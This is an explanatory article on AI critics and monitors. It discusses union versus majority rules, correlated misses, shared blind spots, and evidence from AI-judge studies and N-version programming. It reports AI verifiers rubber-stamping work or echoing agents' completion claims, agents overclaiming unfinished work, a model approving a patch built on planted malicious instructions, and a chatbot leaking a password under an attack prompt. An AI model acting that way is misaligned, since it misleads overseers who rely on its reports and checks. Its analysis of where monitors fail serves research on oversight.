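# Do several independent critics catch more violations than one? The union-of-detections argument and its limits

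## What is peer critique, and what counts as catching a violation?

In peer critique, one or more critics other than the author read an AI system's output and report whether, and where, it breaks a stated rule. In self-critique, the author checks its own work. A critic can be another AI model, an ordinary program or a person. The rule can be a line in a company's policy, a requirement in a software specification or a broad principle such as "do not help anyone commit a crime". Each place where the output breaks the rule is a violation.

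Developers use critics during training, where critiques help decide which answers a model learns to give, and after training, where a critic checks outputs before anyone acts on them. Critics miss violations in both uses. An obvious remedy is to add critics and hold back any output that at least one of them flags, a policy known as the union rule. If the critics' misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss a violation falls rapidly with each added critic. The main question about the method is whether real critics' misses are close to independent.

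### One answer, three critics

Suppose an online shop's AI assistant answers customers under written rules, one of which is never to promise a refund that the refund policy does not allow. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that her headphones arrived six weeks ago and she no longer wants them. The assistant replies with three friendly paragraphs, and the last contains the violation, a sentence saying that the shop will return the full price within five working days.

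Three critics, A, B and C, each receive the rules, the policy, the customer's message and the reply. None of them sees what the others write. Critic A quotes the sentence about the refund and names the rule. Critic B finds nothing wrong. Critic C also flags the reply, but claims that it leaves out the return address, which is in the second paragraph.

Critic A caught the violation and critic B missed it. Whether critic C caught it depends on what the shop needs from a critic. If the shop looks only at verdicts, C's flag counts as a catch, since holding the reply back was the right decision. But the flag gives the shop nothing useful for correcting the reply.

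Researchers face the same choice when they score critics. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI auditor 25 reports of scientific results, each with one wrong value that also appeared in the log and the results file. The auditor flagged 23 of the reports, but only 21 of those flags rested on a sound finding about the fault, and the other two came from wrong calculations. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a scoring program to match reviewers' comments to planted errors. Its standard is even looser, because a comment on the right line earns credit even if it describes some other problem. So detection rates from two studies may not measure the same thing, and counting bare verdicts will, if anything, overstate how many violations the critics caught.

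Sometimes a rule is too vague to apply. If the assistant had written that the shop "will see what it can do" about a refund, it would be unclear whether that was a promise. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) addresses this problem in content moderation at the technology company Cisco. Its definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements and rulings on edge cases. Definitions like this reduced disagreement between AI models by up to 57 times compared with one-paragraph definitions. When models from different makers disagree about a case, Berlin and Swanda take it as a sign of a gap in the rule and fix the rule instead of counting votes.

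A critic can hardly catch a violation of a rule that nobody wrote down. In Dong's study, three families of AI auditors read 110 faulty programs repeatedly and never flagged 57 of them. Two AI raters judged after the fact that, for 44 of those 57, the written specification had not settled the behaviour that the hidden tests required. One of the raters was the AI agent that had run the study, and the judgement was post hoc, so the exact share deserves little weight.

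### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

With the rule and the standard for a catch fixed, every reply falls into one of four boxes. Take 1,000 of the assistant's replies, and suppose that 100 of them contain one forbidden refund promise each and the other 900 are clean. Critic A's record might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Violation present | Violation absent |
|---|---|---|
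| Flagged | 60 (caught) | 45 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 40 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) |

The detection rate, *p*, is the share of violations that the critic flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of clean outputs that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain a violation (60 of 105, or 57%).

Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the critic. If a share π of all outputs contains a violation, then

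precision = π*p* / (π*p* + (1 − π)*f*).

With the same *p* and *f*, critic A's precision would be 84% if 30% of replies broke the rule, but only 11% if 1% did. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) provides an example based on measurements of six AI reviewers reading short programs. When the reviewers had to give an explanation and a fix along with the verdict, 34.7% of their rejections would be of correct programs if one program in ten were faulty, and 12.1% if three in ten were.

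These rates also depend on the labels being right. In the same study, a different set of correctness labels raises the 34.7% to 59.2%. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of the 74 scientific reports that the test had counted as clean, an apparent false-alarm rate of 16%. Dong read each flag and found that eight identified real defects in how the test items had been built.

Different papers call critics judges, verifiers, auditors, monitors or reviewers, and call the detection rate recall or sensitivity. Some treat a *good* output as the positive case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for instance, defines sensitivity as the chance that an AI judge recognises a correct response, so it calls the detection rate for violations specificity.

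### From self-critique to critics from other makers

Critique was first used to train AI assistants in the form of self-critique. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Using a fixed instruction, the researchers then have the model identify ways in which its last response was harmful. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal, and they have it rewrite the response accordingly. They repeated this loop with principles drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and trained the original model on the final revisions. In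 a second stage, a model compared pairs of responses against a principle, and its choices became the basis for the reward in further training. Because the same model wrote and criticised the responses in the first stage, a harm it could not recognise could survive every round.

Two years later McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a separate critic at OpenAI. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. Because the inserted bug was known, contractors could rate whether other critiques of the same code included it, along with other qualities. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, but it also reported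 more bugs that did not exist. The researchers found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. CriticGPT was not fully separate from the ChatGPT versions in the study, since they all started from the same partly trained model.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate the same action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier output in the conversation than when a user supplies it in a new one, especially if the work is bad. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really was the author. Reviewing the work in a fresh session should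 therefore remove much of the bias, even if the critic is the same model.

Several companies go further and use a critic from another developer. In its coding tool Copilot CLI, GitHub had a GPT model from OpenAI review the plans and code of Anthropic's Claude models. GitHub reasoned that a model reviewing its own work still has the blind spots of its training. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT's work. Microsoft offers a similar step in its Researcher agent, where Claude reviews a report drafted by GPT. CrossAudit, the auditing system that Dong studied, will not run if its settings name the same vendor for author and auditor.

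### How much a single verifier misses

All these arrangements still depend on one critic's reading. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such a reading can be trusted. It splits a software or data task among three AI agents. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor does the work from a shorter brief, and a verifier checks the result against the requirements and approves or rejects it. A script then grades the work separately. The verifier can read the files and the executor's test logs but cannot run anything.

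In 1,083 runs there was both a verdict and a grade:

| | Grader failed the work | Grader passed the work |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejected | 394 | 20 |
| Verifier approved | 384 | 285 |

The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 failing submissions, or 49%, so their detection rate was 51%. Their false-alarm rate was under 7%. Precision was 95%, but failing work was very common in this sample. Precision would drop to about 46% if the two rates stayed the same and only one submission in ten failed.

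Some of the misses were not hard cases. Kim and colleagues found verifiers that approved work without looking at the evidence, and others that repeated the executor's claim to have finished. Miss rates also varied by model. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing work, and Gemini-3 Flash approved 77%.

The share of failing work wrongly approved falls from 49% to 22% if another 942 runs, which had no valid verdict, are counted as rejections of failing work. It was 39% on a subset of tasks with audited graders. The verifiers were also small models, and stronger ones with permission to run tests might do better. Even by the lower figures, the verifiers approved a lot of failing work, which is reason enough to want another check. These figures don't measure whether a second verifier would reject the failing work that the first approved.

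### Average rates and particular violations

A detection rate is an average over many violations, so a critic's chance of catching any particular one can be very different. Song tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors, 30 of each of five types. A fresh session of the model that had written the material found 27% of the errors on average. It found 48% of the factual errors and 13% of the failures to handle missing context.

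The spread can be even wider within a type. Critic A's 60% could mean that A has a 60% chance of catching each forbidden refund promise, or that A always catches 60 of the 100 and never catches the other 40, perhaps because catching them requires working out a date. The table is the same in both cases, but having A reread the replies it missed would turn up more violations in the first case and none in the second.

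Repeated runs suggest that many AI critics are closer to the second case. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge assessed whether AI agents that had left work unfinished admitted it in their reports. It read each of the 774 reports eight times and gave 705 of them the same verdict every time. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), another judge, which had to pick the better of two answers, made the same choice in all ten runs on 80% of the items. One of Dong's auditors, run with the setting that minimises randomness, changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of 110 faulty programs. This stability is not evidence of accuracy, and a critic that misses a violation on the first reading will often miss it again.

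### Three meanings of "independent"

People who recommend several critics usually say that the critics should be independent, and they mean at least three different things by it.

Some papers use "independent" to mean separate runs of one model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* describes its ten runs as independent because each started afresh from identical inputs. One run's output cannot influence another's, but all the runs rely on the same training, which is why they so often agree.

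Others use "independent" to mean that the models come from different makers, as GitHub does when it calls its GPT critic an "independent reviewer". Different makers may use different data and methods, so their models may make different mistakes. Song says that whether such models' errors are less correlated is an empirical question.

The third meaning is statistical. Two critics are conditionally independent if, when a violation is present, knowing that one missed it does not change the chance that the other misses it. Suppose critics A and B each miss 40 of the 100 forbidden refund promises. If they are conditionally independent, B misses 40% of the ones A missed, which is 16. If both are bad at working out dates, B may miss all 40 that A missed. The case for the union rule depends on multiplying the critics' chances of missing a violation, and only this third meaning justifies that step.

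The condition "given that a violation is present" matters because any two competent critics will often agree on a mix of good and bad outputs by both being right. They can also agree because they have seen the same hint. Kim and colleagues asked three "independent" AI judges, from three makers, to pass or fail 285 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.74 when they could see the grading script's verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't.

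Keeping critics separate and using ones from different developers removes some of the reasons they miss the same violations. But some violations are still harder to catch than others. If one critic misses a violation, that violation is more likely to be a hard one, so another critic is more likely to miss it too.

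## Why should several independent critics catch more than one?

If two conditionally independent critics each catch 60% of the shop's 100 forbidden refund promises, together they miss 16. A third critic like them would catch about 10 of those 16 and leave about 6. Each added critic catches the same share of what the others missed, so the number of misses shrinks geometrically.

In general, a critic with detection rate *p* misses a given violation with chance 1 − *p*. When the critics are conditionally independent, the chance that they all miss it is the product of their separate chances. For *n* critics with the same *p*, that product is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one of them catches the violation is

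1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Detection rate of each critic | 1 critic | 2 critics | 3 critics | 5 critics | 10 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |

We shouldn't expect real critics to reach the last figure, which means only one miss in ten million. If they had even a slight tendency to miss the same things, the miss rate would be far higher.

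The critics need not be equally good. If their detection rates are *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one critic catches a violation is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). If A and B catch 60% each and a weak third critic catches 30%, all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 11%, and together they catch 89%. For a given average, unequal critics do better. A pair at 90% and 30% catches 93%, compared with 84% for a pair at 60% each.

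*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) provides a rough check, using faults planted in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based program detected 71% of the faults, and a majority of a panel of AI judges detected 87%. If these detections were independent, the two methods together would catch 96% of the faults, and they actually caught 97%. This is a favourable case, though, because a program and a panel of language models work very differently.

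### What the next critic adds

Another critic helps only when it catches a violation that the first *n* all missed, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 0.3, the first critic catches 30% of violations, the second adds 21 percentage points, the third 15 and the tenth just over 1. The gains shrink faster when each critic is stronger. At *p* = 0.8, the second adds 16 points and the third only 3.

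Reaching a target detection rate *T* takes at least log(1 − *T*) / log(1 − *p*) critics, rounded up. A 95% rate takes nine critics at *p* = 0.3, five at 0.5 or two at 0.8, and a 99% rate takes thirteen, seven or three. A single critic that catches 80% therefore matches between four and five that each catch 30%.

Whether these diminishing returns matter depends on how much harm a miss does. Each added critic catches fewer new violations than the last, but it cuts the remaining misses by the same proportion. At *p* = 0.3, adding six or seven critics cuts the misses by a factor of about ten, however few are left. A developer who wants to catch most violations can therefore stop early, but has a reason to keep adding critics if a single miss could be disastrous.

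### Several violations in one output

A long output can break the rules in several places. Suppose it contains *m* violations, and catching one does not change the chance of catching another. The chance that *n* critics catch at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵐ, because all the critics would have to miss all the violations. The chance that they catch every one is (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ᵐ, which is much lower. With four violations and *p* = 0.5:

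| | At least one caught | All four caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 critic | 94% | 6% |
| 3 critics | 99.98% | 59% |
| 7 critics | over 99.99% | 97% |

A single mediocre critic is nearly as useful as several if the shop throws away every flagged reply, because catching one violation is enough to discard the whole reply. But if an employee corrects only the flagged sentences before sending the reply, the customer receives every violation that the critics missed.

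*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether catches within one document are independent. The researchers planted errors in recent scientific preprints and had AI systems review the altered copies. For ten systems and 15 astrophysics papers, the paper-to-paper variation in the number of errors caught averaged 1.04 times what independent catches would produce. A glaring error also did not measurably distract the reviewers from a subtle one nearby. But every altered copy contained four planted errors, so the test can't show whether a lone error would have been easier to catch.

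A critic may be less accurate when it checks many rules at once. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had AI judges check long records of coding agents' work against written requirements. When one request covered four or five requirements instead of one, every judge became less accurate, often by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. On research reports, which were much shorter, the changes were small and mixed. A value of *p* measured one rule at a time may therefore be too high for a critic that applies a whole rulebook.

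### Why a majority vote does worse

A more familiar way to combine opinions is a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out the classic argument for it, a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members are right or wrong independently, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

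The same mathematics makes a majority vote worse than a single critic when each critic catches less than half of violations. If three critics each catch 30% (*p* = 0.3), the chance that at least two of them catch a given violation is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 22%, while the union rule catches 66%. With eleven such critics, the majority catches 8% and the union rule 98%.

A critic with *p* = 0.3 may still be right most of the time. If one reply in ten contains a violation and the critic wrongly flags 5% of clean replies, it judges 88.5% of all replies correctly, mainly by passing the clean ones. That overall accuracy doesn't help a majority vote of such critics catch violations. Under conditional independence, where votes are independent only once the true answer is fixed, the theorem requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong whichever answer is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia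 of Philosophy's courtroom example, a judge must meet that standard for both guilty and innocent defendants.

Under the union rule, one critic's miss cannot cancel another's detection, so any critic with a detection rate above zero raises the total. The detection formula leaves out false alarms, however, which is a weakness when using it to choose critics. Five coin tosses would flag 97% of violations if any heads counts as a flag, and they would flag 97% of clean outputs too. Limiting false alarms is the main reason to prefer a majority vote.

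Peng and colleagues found that majority voting made one judge worse. They had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judge each coding requirement nine times. It was wrong more often than right on about 20% of the requirements. On those requirements, a single verdict was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% of the time, and a majority of nine never. The last figure had to be zero because the researchers used the same nine verdicts to select this group. But the model's overall score also fell by 3.6 points between one vote and nine, while the five other judges gained between 0.6 and 4 points.

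### What has to be true

The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, which repeated runs of one model can lack. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC*, asked an AI judge ten times which of two answers was better. Each verdict was right 74% of the time, so by the formula, the chance that at least one of the ten was right is above 99.999%. But Morandi points out that the verdicts weren't independent, since they came from one model with one prompt, and on some questions all ten made the same mistake.

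Someone also has to act on the critics' flags. Suppose a reviewer checks them and upholds a share *q* of the true ones. The detection rate is then *q*(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ), which cannot exceed *q*. If the reviewer upholds 80%, ten critics with *p* = 0.5 achieve just under 80%, and even a hundred could not exceed it. Morandi applies the same reasoning to a final step in which the model reads its ten verdicts and chooses one. That step was right on 78.6% of questions, compared with 77.7% for a majority vote.

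Finally, *p* must not fall as critics join. People who know that a colleague will check the same item may make less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this in a task modelled on reading mammograms. In theory, two independent inspectors who each find 70% of targets find 91% together. Cymek found no sign of loafing in an experiment where neither partner saw the other's marks. In another, the second inspector saw the first one's marks and spent less time searching. Teams still found more targets than people working alone in both experiments, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second inspector but did not eliminate it.

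Some AI models are far more easily swayed. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models a problem along with a wrong answer that simulated peers had agreed on. With two peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on tasks from a software benchmark fell from 100% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer, even with five peers. These models were solving problems rather than criticising someone else's work, but the result is a good reason to hide critics' findings from each other until all have answered.

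### Usability evaluators

Software designers were using the formula decades before there were AI critics. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, brought together studies of 11 user interfaces. For five of them, an experimenter had watched people try to use the software. For the other six, evaluators had inspected the design against established principles. If an interface has *N* problems and one average person finds a share λ of them, the model predicts that *i* people will find

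*N*(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ).

This is the union formula multiplied by the number of problems. The fitted value of λ averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and the curves followed the data closely for up to 15 people. But nobody knew the true number of problems, so *N* was fitted too. Single evaluators found slightly more problems than the fitted λ implied. Nielsen and Landauer noted that a small positive correlation between the problems different people find would explain this.

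Nielsen and Landauer also used the model to decide when to stop adding evaluators. In their example of a fairly large project, the interface has 41 problems, finding one is worth $15,000 and each extra evaluator costs $600. Hiring is worthwhile up to the sixteenth evaluator, but once fixed costs are included, the return per dollar is highest with about four. The number worth hiring grows slowly with the stakes, rising only from 9 for a small project, with problems worth $1,000 each, to 21 for a very large one, with problems worth $200,000 each and evaluators who cost twice as much.

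Nielsen (2000) popularized the model in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, which advises running many small tests with no more than five users each. With λ at 0.31, five users should find 84% of the problems. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* objects that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about individual differences in how problems are found, and that the usual value of λ is optimistic. It cites a realistic website test in which the formula failed badly. In its own data, the formula held for simple counts of problems, but those counts could have been highly misleading about the problems' frequency and severity.

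An average detection rate can mislead. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and each user has a 60% chance of running into any given easy problem and a 2% chance of running into any given hard one. The average is 31%. If every problem had that chance, five users would find 84% of them. Instead, they would find 99% of the easy problems but only 10% of the hard ones, or 54% overall.

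### Checkers that vote on a chatbot's answers

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) applies the idea to language models. One model writes an answer, and *n* separate runs of a checker model each approve or reject it. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates a new one, repeating until one passes. Requiring all *n* runs to approve is the union rule.

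Let *b* be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let *P*(bad) and *P*(good) be the chances that a bad and a good answer get enough approvals. The failure rate, meaning the share of accepted answers that are bad, is

*b* × *P*(bad) / [*b* × *P*(bad) + (1 − *b*) × *P*(good)].

Under the union rule, a bad answer passes with probability *P*(bad) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ and a good one with probability *P*(good) = (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. For lower approval thresholds, both probabilities come from the binomial distribution. The denominator is the share of attempts that pass. If a check takes *c* times as much compute as generating an answer, the average compute per accepted answer, measured in generations, is 1 + *nc* divided by that share. Checking lowers the failure rate as long as checkers approve good answers more often than bad ones.

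Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer. The model then gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. In the second, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and an attack prompt got it to reveal the password 11 times out of 50. The researchers ran 50 checks on each of these answers. The checkers had a detection rate of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 27% on the maths task, and rates of 82% and 5% on the password task.

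From these data, they made two predictions for each task. The simple one treats all bad answers as equally likely to win a checker's approval. The other gives every sampled answer its own approval rate. They then ran the system with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 answers per task:

| Share of bad answers | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Predicted, one approval rate for all bad answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
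| Predicted, separate approval rates | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Measured | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but the simple predictions match its formula only if three were enough. An earlier version, Watts and Sokol (2024), describes that rule for the password task, where it takes four disapprovals to reject an answer. Requiring all six approvals would bring the predicted failure rate on the maths problem below 0.1%, but only 15% of correct answers would pass, and each accepted answer would cost about 48 times as much as an unchecked one.

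The simple model was less accurate on the password task than the table suggests. The bot leaked the password in 168 of the 1,137 replies it generated, or 15%, well below the 22% used in the prediction. The checkers let through 32 of those leaks, or 19%, compared with 8% under the simple model and about 15% under the model with separate approval rates. Some leaks were evidently much harder for the checkers to catch than others.

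This matters more as the target gets stricter. In the simple model, cutting the failure rate tenfold adds about 3.8 times the price of an unchecked answer on the maths problem and 3.5 times on the password task. With separate approval rates, the same cut adds 9.9 and 13.4 times. Watts and Sokol extrapolate these lines to one failure in a trillion, at 109 and 160 times the unchecked price. Samples of 100 and 50 answers can't support those figures, because they would almost certainly miss a rare bad answer that the checkers nearly always approve.

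Watts and Sokol also prove that, with well-chosen thresholds, the failure rate falls exponentially as spending rises, provided that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. Adding checkers, with a suitable threshold, makes every other answer exponentially less likely to pass than that one. They concede that nobody can guarantee that the answer with the highest approval rate is safe when there are enormously many possible answers. If it is a bad answer, adding checkers in this way makes the system more likely to choose it.

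## What is left of the argument when critics miss the same violations?

Part of the case for several critics holds however their misses are related. Under the union rule, a panel catches every violation that its best critic catches, so its detection rate can't be lower than that critic's. It also can't exceed the sum of all the critics' rates, which it reaches only if no two critics catch the same violation. For critics with detection rates *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the union's detection rate *U* therefore satisfies

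max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ) ≤ *U* ≤ min(1, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ).

If three critics each catch 30 of the shop's 100 forbidden refund promises, together they may catch anywhere from 30, if they all catch the same ones, to 90, if there is no overlap. If their detections were independent, we would expect them to catch about 66.

### Two critics with correlated misses

For two critics, the error correlation ρ determines where between these limits the pair falls. Score a critic 1 for every violation it misses and 0 for every one it catches. Then ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two critics' scores. The chance that both miss a violation is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance of their scores. Writing *q* = 1 − *p* for the miss rate, the covariance is ρ√(*p*₁*q*₁*p*₂*q*₂), so the pair's detection rate is

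1 − *q*₁*q*₂ − ρ√(*p*₁*q*₁*p*₂*q*₂).

If two critics each catch half of the violations, together they catch 75% when ρ = 0, 65% when ρ = 0.4 and 50% when ρ = 1. At ρ = 1 they always miss the same violations, so the second critic adds nothing.

A given correlation between critics' misses increases their joint misses by a larger factor when the critics are good. Two critics that each catch 90% of violations would both miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 4.6% at ρ = 0.4. If each catches 99%, the same correlation raises the joint misses from 0.01% to 0.41%, about forty times as many.

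A low ρ doesn't guarantee that a second critic helps, either. Suppose one critic catches 90% of violations and another catches 30%, all of them among the 90%. The second critic adds no detections, yet ρ is only 0.22. When two critics have very different detection rates, ρ can't be high, even if one critic's catches lie entirely within the other's.

### Some violations are harder than others

Critics can miss the same violations without communicating. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), a study of computer programs at NASA. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the programs' outputs are decided by majority vote. If the programs failed independently, a wrong majority would be extremely rare.

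Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers and described each input by the share of them whose programs would fail on it. The same idea works for critics. Let θ be the chance that a critic, drawn at random from some population, misses a particular violation. Two critics drawn separately both miss that violation with chance θ². Averaged over all violations, the chance that both miss is

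E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance. The term (E[θ])² is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all violations are equally hard to catch. So these critics are independent on each particular violation, but they aren't conditionally independent once the violations are mixed together, which is what the union formula requires.

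Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Under one condition, two similar coins each land tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. Seeing one coin land tails makes the 60% condition more likely, which raises the chance that the other lands tails too.

The effect can be much larger than this, as it was for easy and hard usability problems. Suppose each critic has a 90% chance of catching any violation in the easy half and a 10% chance of catching any in the hard half. The average detection rate is 50%. Five such critics catch

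½(1 − 0.1⁵) + ½(1 − 0.9⁵) = 70.5%

of violations. The average rate alone would suggest 96.9%.

| Number of critics | All violations equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 93.9% |

If critics miss violations independently, each added critic catches the same share of those that remain. Here that share falls from 50% for the first critic to 18% for the second and 11% for the third, then stays at about 10% because nearly all the remaining violations are hard ones. Catching 95% of violations takes 22 critics, compared with five under independence.

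Variation in difficulty can make critics miss the same violations even if no violation is very hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, which uses invented figures, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input makes more than a tenth of programs fail. The average program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. It takes 17 programs to bring a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under independence.

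The same pattern appears in models of hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* builds on earlier work, including a 1987 model by Hughes. In that work, redundant components are less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently, whenever their chance of failing varies with the operating environment.

### A shared blind spot sets a ceiling

If every critic has at least a small chance of catching each violation, enough critics will eventually catch nearly all of them. A shared blind spot removes that guarantee. If a share *b* of violations lies in the blind spot, no number of critics can catch more than 1 − *b*. If each critic catches a share *p* of all violations, and the critics are independent outside the blind spot, *n* of them catch

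(1 − *b*)[1 − (1 − *p*/(1 − *b*))ⁿ].

If each critic catches *p* = 50% of all violations and every critic misses the same 20%, then each catches 62.5% of the violations it is able to catch. Two critics together catch 69% of all violations, not far below the 75% expected under independence. Five catch 79.4%, and even a thousand can't exceed 80%. A test with two critics could easily make the problem look mild, even though most of the violations that five critics miss are ones that no additional critic would catch.

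In Dong's study, 57 of the 110 faulty programs were never flagged by any AI auditor. This suggests that a blind spot can be large, though unclear specifications probably explain many of the misses. The blind spot also depends on which critics are used, so adding a different kind of critic may shrink it, but adding more of the same kind won't.

Shared misses become a problem sooner under a majority vote, because adding critics makes any violation that most critics miss more likely to pass. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which a voting system was most reliable with seven programs and became less reliable as more were added.

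### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The theory shows that separate work doesn't guarantee independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how far real programs depart from independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs to one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar reflections, evaluate 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

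Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, a different set for each, before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a carefully tested reference program, and counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they failed independently.

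| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some pairs were far worse than this average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those inputs. If the two programs had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure. Two critics under the union rule miss a violation only when both miss it. A system that likewise failed only when both programs failed would have been no more reliable than program 8 alone.

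Several programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson saw no flaw in the specification that would explain these errors.

Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers report that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, but were exposed by the same unusual inputs. Similarly, one critic might miss a refund promise because it miscounts the days since delivery, and another because it misreads the customer's message. Their misses aren't necessarily independent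 just because they pass the reply for different reasons.

Adding a second program still helped a lot on average. Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When Does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that pairs in this experiment failed together far less often than single programs failed. By the published counts, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the average pair failed together on 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on 0.4. The second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 54, compared with nearly 2,000 under independence.

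### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own later experiment had produced very few identical faults.

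Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates, though one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. The 200 tests only screened programs that the students had already tested themselves. The Pascal program in the later UCLA experiment had 1,288 lines, while Knight and Leveson's programs averaged 554, and both are small by industry standards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom to differ.

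Their most important reply was that the UCLA researchers had looked for identical faults. Independence is about whether programs fail on the same inputs, and the published papers didn't test that. A NASA-led group that included one of the objectors tested it on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

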